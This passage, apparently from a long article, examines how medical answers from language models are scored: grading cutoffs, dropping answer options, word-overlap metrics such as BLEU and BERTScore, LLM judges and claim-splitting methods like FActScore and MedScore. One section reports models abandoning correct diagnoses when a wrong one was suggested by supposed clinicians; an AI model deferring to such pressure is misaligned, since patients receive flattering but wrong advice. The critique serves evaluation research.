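| Poor | Major errors that could mislead clinicians or lead to harm | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | Moderate inaccuracies; harm is unlikely, but the answer needs clarification | 9 | 1 |
| Good | Only minor inaccuracies; generally safe to use | 14 | 6 |
| Excellent | Fully accurate; needs no clarification | 1 | 19 |

Before the analysis, the team decided to count answers rated good or excellent as agreeing with the guideline. They could have set the cutoff at two other points on the rating scale.

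| Answers that count as accurate | Consensus Premium | GPT-4o | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent only | 1 of 26 (3.8%) | 19 of 26 (73.1%) | 69.2 points |
| Good or excellent | 15 of 26 (57.7%) | 25 of 26 (96.2%) | 38.5 points |
| All except poor | 24 of 26 (92.3%) | 26 of 26 (100%) | 7.7 points |

Consensus Premium's accuracy on the same answers is 3.8%, 57.7% or 92.3%, depending on the cutoff for counting an answer as right, and GPT-4o is either far better or only slightly better. Each cutoff has a sensible clinical meaning. The strictest suits someone who wants to use the answers without checking them, and the most lenient suits someone who wants to know how often a system makes a dangerous mistake. An author who chose the cutoff after seeing the ratings could support almost any conclusion about Consensus Premium, so it matters that Alalman's team chose theirs in advance.

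Averaging the ratings avoids the cut-off, but the resulting percentage depends on how the ratings are converted. The mean is 2.54 for Consensus Premium and 3.69 for GPT-4o. Dividing by the maximum of 4 gives 63% and 92%, but a system whose answers were all poor would still get 25%. Subtracting 1 first, so that the scale runs from 0 to 3, gives 51% and 90%. A score of "92%" could therefore be GPT-4o's mean rating divided by 4 or the share of Consensus Premium's answers that were not poor.

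A set of answers can have a perfect median score even when many of them are inaccurate. *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines* (Zhao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 150 questions about Chinese medicine, in English and in Chinese. Experts rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and the paper reports means and medians without setting a cut-off for a correct answer. On 40 English questions about choosing a medicine, GPT-4o's median was 5 and its mean was 3.40. Its lower quartile was 1, so about a quarter or more of its answers were rated completely inaccurate. When the models answered these questions in Chinese, seven of the eight had a median of 5, although their means ranged from 3.15 to 4.15.

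The rule for combining several graders' ratings can also change the result. For most questions, Zhao's team used the majority rating of five experts, but took the lowest rating when four or more of them disagreed, so one harsh expert could decide the rating of a disputed answer. Alalman's surgeons instead discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a rating.

Ratings may also depend on length. GPT-4o's answers to the hip questions averaged 78 words, and Consensus Premium's averaged 32. Alalman's team found that, among answers from the same system, one twice as long had about ten times the odds of a higher accuracy rating. The longer answers may have been better, or the surgeons may have been more impressed by them, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

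It is best to publish the number of answers at each rating, as Alalman's team did, so that readers can choose the cutoff between right and wrong that suits their own use.

### What happens when the options disappear

Patients do not give a model four possible answers to choose from. To see how much the options help, Nananukul and Kejriwal asked twelve models the same questions without the options and had the answers graded for meaning. They used 2,576 questions, excluding PubMedQA because a yes, no or maybe question stays the same without its options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them.

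Every model scored lower. The drop was smallest for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and largest for MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, from 78.8% to 38.8%. The larger MedGemma 27B fell from fifth place to eighth, while GPT-OSS 20B, a general model, rose from tenth to seventh.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, then

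multiple-choice accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

An accuracy of 82.3% gives *k* = 76.4%, so blind guessing would account for about 6 of the 31 points. The models must have done much better than guess. If they also got every question right that they could answer without options, they picked the correct option for about 64% of the others. They may have recognised the right answer when they saw it, or ruled out the wrong ones.

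The options also contain clues. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) asked models about individual hospital patients' records, both with options and as open questions. Without seeing the records, Qwen2.5 32B chose the right option 58% of the time, but its open answers scored about 1 out of 100 for correctness. AlMannaa's team take the multiple-choice result as a sign that the model had memorised the material, but memory should have helped with the open questions too, so clues in the options seem a likelier explanation.

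Part of the 31-point drop must come from the questions rather than the models, because some exam questions cannot be answered without their options. "Which of the following is least likely?" makes no sense without the list, and other questions refer to an image that the text does not include. Nananukul and Kejriwal's sets contain such questions. One asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the key is CRISPR. A model that named zinc-finger nucleases, another real gene-editing tool, would probably have its correct answer marked wrong.

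Researchers can screen out these questions first. At least one developer trains a medical model on converted exam questions and drops any that ask for an exception, need a missing image or heart tracing, or can't be answered from the text alone. Taveekitworachai's team had a language model convert only the questions it judged suitable.

The ROUNDS results suggest that such questions do not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Fang and colleagues used only cases that ask for a diagnosis, which usually make sense without a list of options. They gave the details of each case over several turns of a conversation, then asked for the diagnosis. Across seven models and 1,035 cases, accuracy was 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. The next table compares the drop in the two studies on the question sets that both used.

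| Question set | Drop for twelve models, all questions | Drop for seven models, diagnosis questions only |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 28.7 points (88.0% to 59.3%) | 17.9 points (73.7% to 55.8%) |
| MedMCQA | 35.6 points (76.3% to 40.7%) | 14.1 points (85.7% to 71.6%) |
| MedBullets | 28.4 points (78.0% to 49.6%) | 23.8 points (63.1% to 39.3%) |

The difference is greatest for MedMCQA, which consists largely of short factual questions and so probably has the most questions that depend on their options. But the models and the grading rules also differed, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. The largest drop in ROUNDS, from 79.7% to 44.3%, was on a set of 100 public skin cases, even though all of them ask for a diagnosis. Since the physicians rejected almost a third of the matches they reviewed, the accuracies without options are more likely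 to be too high than too low.

Taveekitworachai's team got more mixed results. Of their 15 models, seven scored at least three points higher without options. Qwen2.5 14B rose from 35.88% to 45.33%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58.68% to 49.20%. The team suggests that the smaller open models keep their knowledge whatever the format, while the stronger models rely more on cues in the options. However, the open test contained only questions that could be converted, so the two tests were not equally hard. Some small models may also have lost marks for formatting. Qwen2.5 7B scored 13.43% on multiple choice with a plain prompt, but 31.24% when the prompt asked it to reason first.

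The same study also tested ranked lists of possible answers, a format closer to how doctors work. If a list counts as correct whenever it contains the reference answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rises from 49.20% with a single answer to 68.46%. This rule rewards long lists, and MedGemma 4B's lists averaged 95 entries. A common remedy is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a list 1 point if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third, and so on, and 0 if it is missing. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 58.85% and MedGemma 4B scores 38.65%, down from 53.34% for MedGemma 4B when position is ignored.

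Multiple-choice accuracy is a poor estimate of how often a model's free-text answers are right. Anyone comparing two published accuracies should first check whether both studies showed the models the answer options.

### Quality grades instead of accuracy

Some researchers do not calculate accuracy for open answers. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, wrote 90 questions based on the 2025 GOLD report, an international guideline on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that makes breathing difficult. A third were yes-or-no, a third multiple choice and a third open. The team asked six models all 90 questions every day for a week.

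They calculated accuracy for the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions together. Open answers got a grade instead: high if they followed the guideline fully, moderate if they gave the main recommendation but left out secondary details, and low if they missed the main recommendation or contradicted the guideline. The grades were worth 1, 0.7 and 0.3 points:

weighted score = (high × 1 + moderate × 0.7 + low × 0.3) / all open answers

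Gemini 3 had the lowest accuracy (89.5%) but the highest weighted score (96.5%). Kimi K1.5 had the highest accuracy (97.1%) and came fifth of six on the weighted score (93.4%). Al-waqeerah's team conclude that some models are better at retrieving facts and others at clinical reasoning. This is possible, but the two scores also come from different questions and grading methods.

The weighted score is not the percentage of correct answers, since a model that got every open question wrong would still score 30%. Comparing it with an accuracy requires deciding whether a moderate answer counts as correct, and the published counts show the accuracy under each choice.

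| Model | Accuracy, yes/no and multiple choice | Weighted score, open answers | Only high counts as correct | High or moderate counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 89.5% | 96.5% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| Grok | 94.5% | 96.4% | 88.6% | 99.5% |
| Manus | 95.5% | 94.1% | 84.3% | 97.1% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 94.0% | 94.1% | 82.9% | 98.1% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 97.1% | 93.4% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92.4% | 91.8% | 73.8% | 99.0% |

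Here the cut-off changes the order of the models as well as the gaps between them. DeepSeek-V3.2 is last if only high-rated answers count as right and third if moderate ones do too, because it often left out details but almost never missed the main recommendation. Manus drops from third to last with the same change. Al-waqeerah's team report that the ranking was stable when they tried other weights, but none of those weights gave moderate answers full credit.

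Across all six models, 83.2% of the open answers were rated high and 98.6% were rated high or moderate, while the models got 92.1% of the multiple-choice questions right. Open questions therefore seem harder than multiple choice if only high answers count as right, but easier if moderate answers count too.

### What one mark hides

An answer with serious faults can still be marked correct. The warfarin answer advises against ibuprofen, so a grader who checks only that advice will mark it correct, even though it makes a false claim about paracetamol and omits a referral to a doctor.

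Incomplete answers are common. The surgeons in Alalman's study rated how comprehensive each answer was, as well as how accurate. They rated 15 of Consensus Premium's 26 answers good or excellent for accuracy, but only 8 comprehensive. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden the tool's main weakness, which was that it left things out.

Unsupported additions are harder to notice. For the questions about hospital records, AlMannaa's team had a language model give each open answer three marks from 1 to 5. Correctness fell if the answer contradicted or missed facts in the reference, completeness fell if it left out parts of the reference, and faithfulness fell if it contained unsupported statements. They told the grader not to lower the correctness mark for extra information that was compatible with the reference. In their example for completeness, the reference mentions a fever and the answer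 mentions a fever and a headache. The answer gets full marks for completeness, and it would also get full marks for correctness even if the patient never had a headache.

When AlMannaa's team examined cases where their measures disagreed, they found one answer that made the right main claim but added an unsupported recommendation, and another that gave the right reason for the patient's visit but added an invented symptom. Both counted as correct under the grader's rules. In a hospital, an invented symptom could lead to a needless test or the wrong treatment.

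A lenient rule for correctness can also favour models that write more. QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 81% for correctness on questions that required several documents, against 77% for Qwen2.5 32B, but it had no advantage on two stricter comparisons with the reference. AlMannaa's team attribute this to answers that go beyond the reference without contradicting it. Some of the extra material may have been useful, but the correctness score does not separate useful additions from invented ones. The faithfulness score is meant to separate them, though it can be too strict and penalise harmless details.

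Marking answers wrong also hides differences between them. In ROUNDS, a model that declined to give a diagnosis got the same mark as one that named the wrong disease, although a patient who hears "I can't tell" is more likely to see a doctor than one who hears the wrong diagnosis.

The mark also applies to only one point in a conversation. After the models had given a diagnosis, Fang and colleagues suggested a wrong one and asked them to reconsider. Average accuracy on the MedQA cases was 51.5% when they attributed the suggestion to neighbours with no medical training, and 29.8% when they attributed it to experienced clinicians. Models that were right at first switched to a wrong diagnosis more often than they declined to answer. Researchers can measure this with little extra work by counting wrong answers and refusals separately, and by scoring both the first and last answers in a conversation.

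## Comparing the wording with a reference answer

A program can also score a free-text answer by measuring how closely its wording matches a reference answer, usually one that an expert wrote. The best-known scores of this kind are BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. They apply the formulas for precision and recall to words or short runs of words instead of medical statements. This makes them fast and cheap to run, but an answer can score well while giving the opposite advice to the reference.

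### How the scores work

The simplest comparison counts single words. Word-level precision is the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference, and word-level recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the answer.

BLEU dates from 2002 and was meant for machine translation. It is a form of precision. The program takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the answer (n-grams) and works out what share of them also occur in the reference. With *p*₁ to *p*₄ as these four shares,

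BLEU = brevity penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

The brevity penalty is there because a very short answer can easily have high precision. For an answer of *c* words and a reference of *r* words, the penalty is e^(1 − *r*/*c*) if the answer is shorter than the reference, and 1 otherwise.

ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries, mainly measures recall. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. Many programs now report the F1 version, and papers do not always specify which version they used.

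BERTScore, from 2019, compares words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. To calculate precision, BERTScore finds the closest match in the reference for each word in the answer, then averages the similarities. Recall is the same average for the reference's words, matched against the answer. Papers usually report the F1 of the two.

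All three scores are older than today's language models. McKinney and colleagues point out that these scores suit shorter, more constrained text and are often inadequate for the long answers that models now write.

### An answer that drops "not"

Suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". The table gives scores for a dangerous answer that leaves out one word, a safe paraphrase, and the full 58-word answer about the swollen knee.

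| | "Do take ibuprofen with warfarin" | "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on warfarin" | The knee answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Word-level precision | 5/5 = 100% | 2/7 = 29% | 4/58 = 7% |
| Word-level recall | 5/6 = 83% | 2/6 = 33% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Word-level F1 | 91% | 31% | 12.5% |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 91% | 31% | 6% |
| BLEU | 58% | 0% | 0% |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the safe paraphrase on every measure. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference are 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2. Their geometric mean is 0.71, and multiplying it by a brevity penalty of 0.82 gives a BLEU score of 0.58. The safe paraphrase has no two consecutive words in common with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero unless the software adds a small correction.

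The knee answer scores badly because it is much longer than the reference, and every extra word lowers its word-level precision, even if the information it adds is true. Its precision was 87.5% when counted by claims. One of its four matching words, "not", comes from its false claim that paracetamol "does not affect warfarin". Deleting that claim would make the answer more accurate but cut its word-level recall from 67% to 50%.

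Word order can also matter. If the reference answer is "Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen", the answer "Take ibuprofen, not paracetamol" has word-level precision and recall of 100% because it contains the same words. ROUGE-L, which takes order into account, still gives it 50%. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) describes all three problems: high scores for opposite meanings, low scores for paraphrases and, in the simplest versions, high scores for jumbled words.

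Writing several reference answers helps with paraphrases, since the safe answer would score 100% if one reference used the same words. But the dangerous answer would still match the original reference.

BERTScore should also treat paraphrases more fairly. *StethoLM* (2026), which tests a model that interprets heart and lung sounds, prefers BERTScore because it can match "basilar crepitations" with "crackles at the lung bases". But a missing "not" removes only one of the words being averaged, so it may barely change the score. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that BERTScore and BLEURT, a similar score, fail to distinguish sentences from their negated versions. BLEURT gave one negated sentence 0.67 out of 1. *StethoLM* therefore also reports diagnostic accuracy, judged by a language model.

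*Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the point about paraphrases. In this study, a language model reworded medical answers six times. BLEU and ROUGE scores barely changed, while the marks from an LLM judge (a language model used as the grader) changed most. The paper suggests this is because rewording usually keeps the medical terms. The BLEU and ROUGE scores may also have started too low to fall much. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore rose and fell together in the study, so reporting all three adds little.

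### How well the scores track clinicians

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) introduces a large set of medical tests for language models. To check its scoring, the team asked 20 clinicians to rate 56 model outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity. A panel of three LLM judges rated the same outputs. The next table gives the intraclass correlation with the clinicians' ratings, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. The intervals and the split by task come from the preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025).

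| | All 56 outputs (95% interval) | 31 clinical notes | 25 answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of LLM judges | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.67) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0 to 0.63) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The intervals in MedHELM are far too wide to support its conclusion that the panel outperforms the older scores. ROUGE-L did better than the panel on clinical notes, and BERTScore did slightly better on answers to patients. The panel was clearly better than the older scores in 32–34% of cases and clearly worse in 27–29%. Clinicians also agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any score can match them.

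*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) used much more data, with 16,041 expert judgements of answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese. The table shows how strongly three of the scores correlated with the experts' ratings. Each figure is the average of three correlation coefficients. A correlation of 1 means the score and the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

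| Questions | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin problems, English | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| General health, English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Wounds, English | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Skin problems, Chinese | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Online consultations, Chinese | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Wounds, Chinese | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

ROUGE-L is weak throughout, but BERTScore does at least as well as GPT-4o on three of the six sets, two of them Chinese. Yim's team thinks this is because the Chinese answers to those questions were shorter, so their wording could vary less. The raters' instructions may also have helped, since the Chinese answers were rated on consistency with the reference, whereas the English raters could use their own judgement.

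Yim's team also scored doctors' own answers by comparing one doctor's answer to each wound question with two colleagues' answers. In English, the doctors' answers averaged 0.05 on BLEU, 0.44 on ROUGE-L and 0.66 on BERTScore, although other experts found 97.5% of them acceptable. GPT-4o's answers scored slightly higher on all three, but experts found fewer of them acceptable (86%). A BLEU of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that 5% of an answer is correct, and a model that matches doctors on these scores may still give worse answers.

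A reference can also contain facts that the model's input does not support. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) compared models' summaries of hospital stays with those written by doctors. Most of the facts in the doctors' summaries had no identifiable support in the records the models received. For a general-purpose model, ROUGE-L correlated at 0.49 with how much of this unsupported content the summary reproduced, but at only 0.10 with how much supported content it recovered. A model could therefore get a high score by guessing what the doctor wrote.

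The scores performed worst on long explanations. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedThink-Bench, 500 difficult questions for which medical experts wrote step-by-step reasoning. Twelve models explained their answers, and experts graded the explanations.

| Method | Correlation with experts | Average time to grade |
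|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore | −0.17 to 0.45 | 9 minutes for all five |
| LLM judge without the experts' reasoning | 0.01 to 0.27 | not given |
| LLM judge with the experts' reasoning | 0.68 to 0.87 | 5.2 hours |
| Human experts | – | 61.8 hours |

The LLM judge did better than the wording scores only when it could see the reference. The reference was therefore useful, and the weakness of BLEU and the other wording scores lies in how they compare the answer with it. With the reference, the judge could check whether the explanation included each step of the experts' reasoning, however it was worded.

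### Ranking models and judging single answers

A score that is wrong about many individual answers can still rank models in roughly the right order. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tested this with 100 short-answer medical questions in Arabic. Two final-year medical students marked the 1,800 answers from 18 models, except for 54 that matched the reference exactly and were counted as correct. Across the 18 models, the average mark had a correlation of 0.80 with the average BERTScore and 0.98 with the percentage of answers that an LLM judge, GPT-5.2, marked correct.

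| Model | BERTScore (out of 100) | Correct, LLM judge | Correct, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 64% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 62% | 84% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 61.2 | 26% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2 | 2% | 6.5% |

These correlations are high partly because the models differ so much, from 6.5% to 87.5% correct. BERTScore easily separates Mistral 7B from the rest, but it places Mistral Small above Claude Opus, which got far more answers right. The LLM judge has a nearly perfect correlation, yet it passed only 62% of GPT-5.2's answers, while the students passed 84%. A correlation can be high even when one grader is much stricter, because it measures only whether two sets of marks rise and fall together. Both students judged the reference answer wrong for about 6% of the questions, which could explain only a small part of the gap.

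Averaging also hides the score's errors on single answers. Suppose correct answers score 65 on average and wrong ones 55, both with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a wrong answer will outscore a correct one about 32% of the time, so the score is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose also that one model gets 80% of its answers right and another gets 40%. Their expected averages are 63 and 59, and with 100 answers each, the better model will have the higher average about 96% of the time, because most of the random errors cancel out.

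Averaging over more answers does not remove errors that come from a model's style. On MedThink-Bench, Med42-70B had the highest average BERTScore of the twelve models but the lowest average mark from the experts. In the Arabic study, one attempt at further training left a model producing repetitive text, yet its BERTScore rose from 60.0 to 90.1, the highest of the models compared.

Correlations across models therefore can't justify using a score to check single answers. The relevant evidence for that use is a correlation calculated answer by answer, as in MORQA.

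### When wording overlap is still useful

Overlap is most useful when the wording matters. A model that copies a dose from a guideline should not change it, so a difference in wording may well be an error. In *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026), models answered clinicians' questions by selecting text from hospital guidelines instead of writing their own. For 96 questions about acute care, the reference answers were also lines from the guidelines. The table compares two of the methods, using the same model. In one, the model chose the numbers of all the relevant lines, and in the other it copied the smallest safe set of sentences. Three clinicians reviewed the results.

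| | All relevant lines | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level precision | 54% | 74% |
| Word-level recall | 94% | 80% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Clinicians: "just right" | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Clinicians: major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Clinicians: major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

ROUGE-L favours the smallest safe set, which left out something important in one in six answers. Ive's team describes ROUGE-L as a kind of recall, but its values here are within 0.01 of the word-level F1, so it gives longer answers lower scores. Word-level recall and precision, reported separately, match much better the clinicians' finding that the first method left out less and added more. The extra text came straight from the guideline, so low precision here meant too much information rather than false information.

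Overlap can also give a rough idea of completeness when reports follow a standard format. In *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026), a study of reports on dental CT scans, higher BLEU and ROUGE-L scores were associated with fewer omissions (correlations of −0.45 to −0.48) and, less strongly, with fewer incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36). A team could use the scores to spot quickly when a new version of its software has started leaving things out, but experts would still need to check whether the reports are correct.

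The same overlap score can mean different things depending on how the references were written. On the acute care questions, copying sentences from the guideline scored 0.75 on ROUGE-L. The same model and method scored 0.41 on 50 mostly cancer-related questions from another hospital trust, where clinicians had written the references in their own words. The second set of guidelines was also about four times as long, which probably made the task harder. To compare two published overlap scores, readers need to know whether the references were copied from a source or written freely, and how many there were for each question.

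## Counting how many of an answer's claims are correct

A grader can split an answer into short claims and check each one against a source instead of comparing wording. The share of claims that the source supports is the answer's precision. For the warfarin answer, precision is 7 of 8, or 87.5%.

### The original method

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this the usual way to score long answers. They found that a sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so even a verdict on a single sentence could mislead. They asked three systems to write short biographies of 183 people and scored them in three steps:

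1. **Split.** A language model drafted a list of "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and people corrected the list.
2. **Check.** Other people looked up each fact in Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
3. **Count.** An answer's score is the number of supported facts divided by the number of all its facts. A model's score is the average over the answers it gave.

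InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. The denominator includes irrelevant facts, and without them Perplexity would score about 85%. The scores exclude refusals. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests, and counting these as zero would lower its score to 50.0%.

Scoring by hand cost $4 per answer, so Min and colleagues also wrote a program that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge whether they support each fact. The best version for each system came within two points of the human score. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's biographies from memory, without the passages, it scored them at 82.1%, compared with the human score of 42.5%. A close average can hide mistakes on single facts. With passages, ChatGPT judged single facts better than a smaller model did, but its averages were sometimes further off. Its errors were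 mostly unsupported facts that it accepted, while the smaller model's errors cancelled out.

The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but medical advice often does not. For example, paracetamol limits differ between Britain and British Columbia.

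Later methods keep the three steps but change one or more of them. SAFE checks claims with Google searches instead of Wikipedia. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changes the splitting to extract only verifiable claims, because FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as something that a source could confirm or refute. *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines verifiable claims as descriptions of a single event or state with all the necessary modifiers. *MedScore* and *MedSNIP*, both discussed below, adapt the splitting to medicine.

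### Why medical answers split badly

A biography consists mostly of plain statements such as "Michael Collins was a pilot". Medical advice contains several kinds of sentence that are harder to split:

- **Conditions.** "If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor" is sensible, but "You should call a doctor" is a different piece of advice.
- **Instructions.** "Start with small steps" is neither true nor false.
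- **References to the patient.** Nobody can check "Ice is good for this situation" without knowing the situation, and no textbook can confirm "you are experiencing pain".
- **Reassurance.** "Your pain can be very tiring" is there to show sympathy.

*DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain hospital discharge to patients, instructs the model that splits answers into claims to extract nothing from reassurance. This is sensible for "I'm here to help", but "this is probably nothing serious" also sounds reassuring and could be dangerously wrong, so the splitter should keep it.

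Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, sorted the faults they found in split medical answers into seven types.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim reports an event or expresses sympathy | "I spoke to your doctor" |
| Hallucinated | The claim adds or distorts something | "The tests are rare", from advice that applied only *if* they were rare |
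| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition | "They may recommend that you see a specialist", from the same advice |
| Incorrectly structured | The claim is an instruction or reported speech | "Take ibuprofen for your pain" |
| Context-dependent | The claim makes no sense alone | "Ice is good for this situation" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another | "Quick weight loss is not healthy" and "Quick weight loss is never healthy" |
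| Omitted | The splitter misses something that needs checking | No claims from an answer that mentions starving yourself or taking laxatives to lose weight |

MedScore gives the splitter the whole answer as context and tells it to keep conditions, remove phrases such as "I think", and turn instructions into statements. For example, it turns the advice about rare tests into "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful", which a checker can look up.

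Rewriting can also hide an error. One answer in their data advises someone with a fever to bathe in lukewarm water with rubbing alcohol in it. MedScore splits this into the claims that bathing in lukewarm water is a suggested method for managing a fever and that "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water". Both are literally true, but the advice is dangerous because the body can absorb the alcohol. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes a similar problem, in which a biography gives a wrong birth date, the splitter writes the right one, and the checker marks the claim correct. Graders should therefore compare some of the claims with the original sentences before trusting a score.

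### The same answers with very different scores

To test MedScore, Huang and colleagues collected 300 patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. A language model rewrote the doctors' replies in a friendlier style, with instructions not to add any diagnoses or treatments. Three methods then split each rewritten answer into claims.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
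| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers with no claims at all | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
| Valid claims, from a manual check of three answers | 14 of 75 (19%) | 28 of 39 (72%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

FActScore splits answers too finely, and most of its claims are invalid. Most of VeriScore's claims are valid, but it extracts few, and none from 44 of the 300 answers. MedScore falls between the two and yields the largest number of valid claims.

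However, the last row covers only three answers, or 1% of the set. The gap between FActScore and the others is probably large enough to be real, but one more faulty claim would lower VeriScore's figure by ten points. *MedScore*'s main result, that it extracts up to three times as many valid claims as existing methods, seems to rest on this check. The team also developed MedScore's prompt on the same set of answers. On a second set, written by ordinary users of Yahoo! Answers, MedScore found no claims in 10% of answers and VeriScore found none in 54%.

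The team then checked the claims in four ways: with the general model GPT-4o, with the medical model OpenBioLLM, against the doctor's original reply, and against a library of medical texts. The first two checks relied only on what the models had learned in training.

| Share of claims marked true | GPT-4o | OpenBioLLM | Doctor's reply | Medical library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
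| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

Scores for the same answers range from 32% to 95% depending on the checker, and much of the variation comes from how each checker treats faulty claims. GPT-4o was prompted to answer "False" whenever it could not verify a claim, so a sentence about what "your doctor wanted" counted as a medical error. OpenBioLLM accepted most of the faulty claims. Checking against the doctor's reply shows only whether the rewriting was faithful, since a mistake by the doctor would count as correct. When claims were checked against the library, true ones often failed because the search found no relevant passage, while very vague ones passed because they matched many passages.

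VeriScore usually gives slightly higher scores than MedScore. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller denominator, but the numerator shrinks too. A likelier reason is that VeriScore keeps the claims that are easiest to confirm, and answers with no claims are left out of the average. Huang and colleagues recommend using several scores rather than one. Two published scores are comparable only if both studies used the same splitter, checker and source.

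### Keeping related statements together

Even when claims are perfectly worded, checking them separately can miss how they relate. For example, "A because B" can be wrong even if A and B are both true. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, therefore grouped claims that belong together, such as a laboratory value and its normal range, into "snippets". They grouped 5,755 claims from 276 answers into 2,524 snippets by hand. Doctors had already marked each claim true or false.

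Six language models then tried to spot the false claims or snippets from memory. All six did better with the snippets. GPT-5.4's F1 score for finding false items rose from 0.32 to 0.43, and GPT-4o's from 0.34 to 0.40. Among the snippets that combine several claims, the gain was largest for chains of causes and conditions. Clearer wording explained about a quarter of the gain on combined snippets, so most of it came from the grouping.

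The benefit was less reliable when a program grouped the claims. With the method that most resembled the manual process, four of the six models did worse than they did with separate claims. Even the best score, 0.43, is low.

A claim's truth can also depend on the patient. The annotators judged snippets both as general statements and as statements about the particular case, and the two judgments differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). Judging by the published error rates, roughly 100 of these were wrong in general but right for the patient, and about 20 were the reverse.

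Grouping claims also changes precision. The warfarin answer has four sentences, and the second contains the false claim that paracetamol does not affect warfarin. Scoring by sentence gives a precision of 3 of 4, or 75%, instead of 87.5%.

### Claims that the source does not cover

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) report a more thorough check by doctors of how well answers are split into claims, in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* They asked AI systems questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence, and split the answers using a series of prompts that also filled in missing context and removed irrelevant or repeated claims. Two doctors examined 469 claims from 200 sentences and found 96.4% faithful to the original sentence and 96.0% complete. They found no redundancy in 90.5% of the sentences. Splitting can therefore work well,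 although scientific conclusions are probably easier to split than conversational advice.

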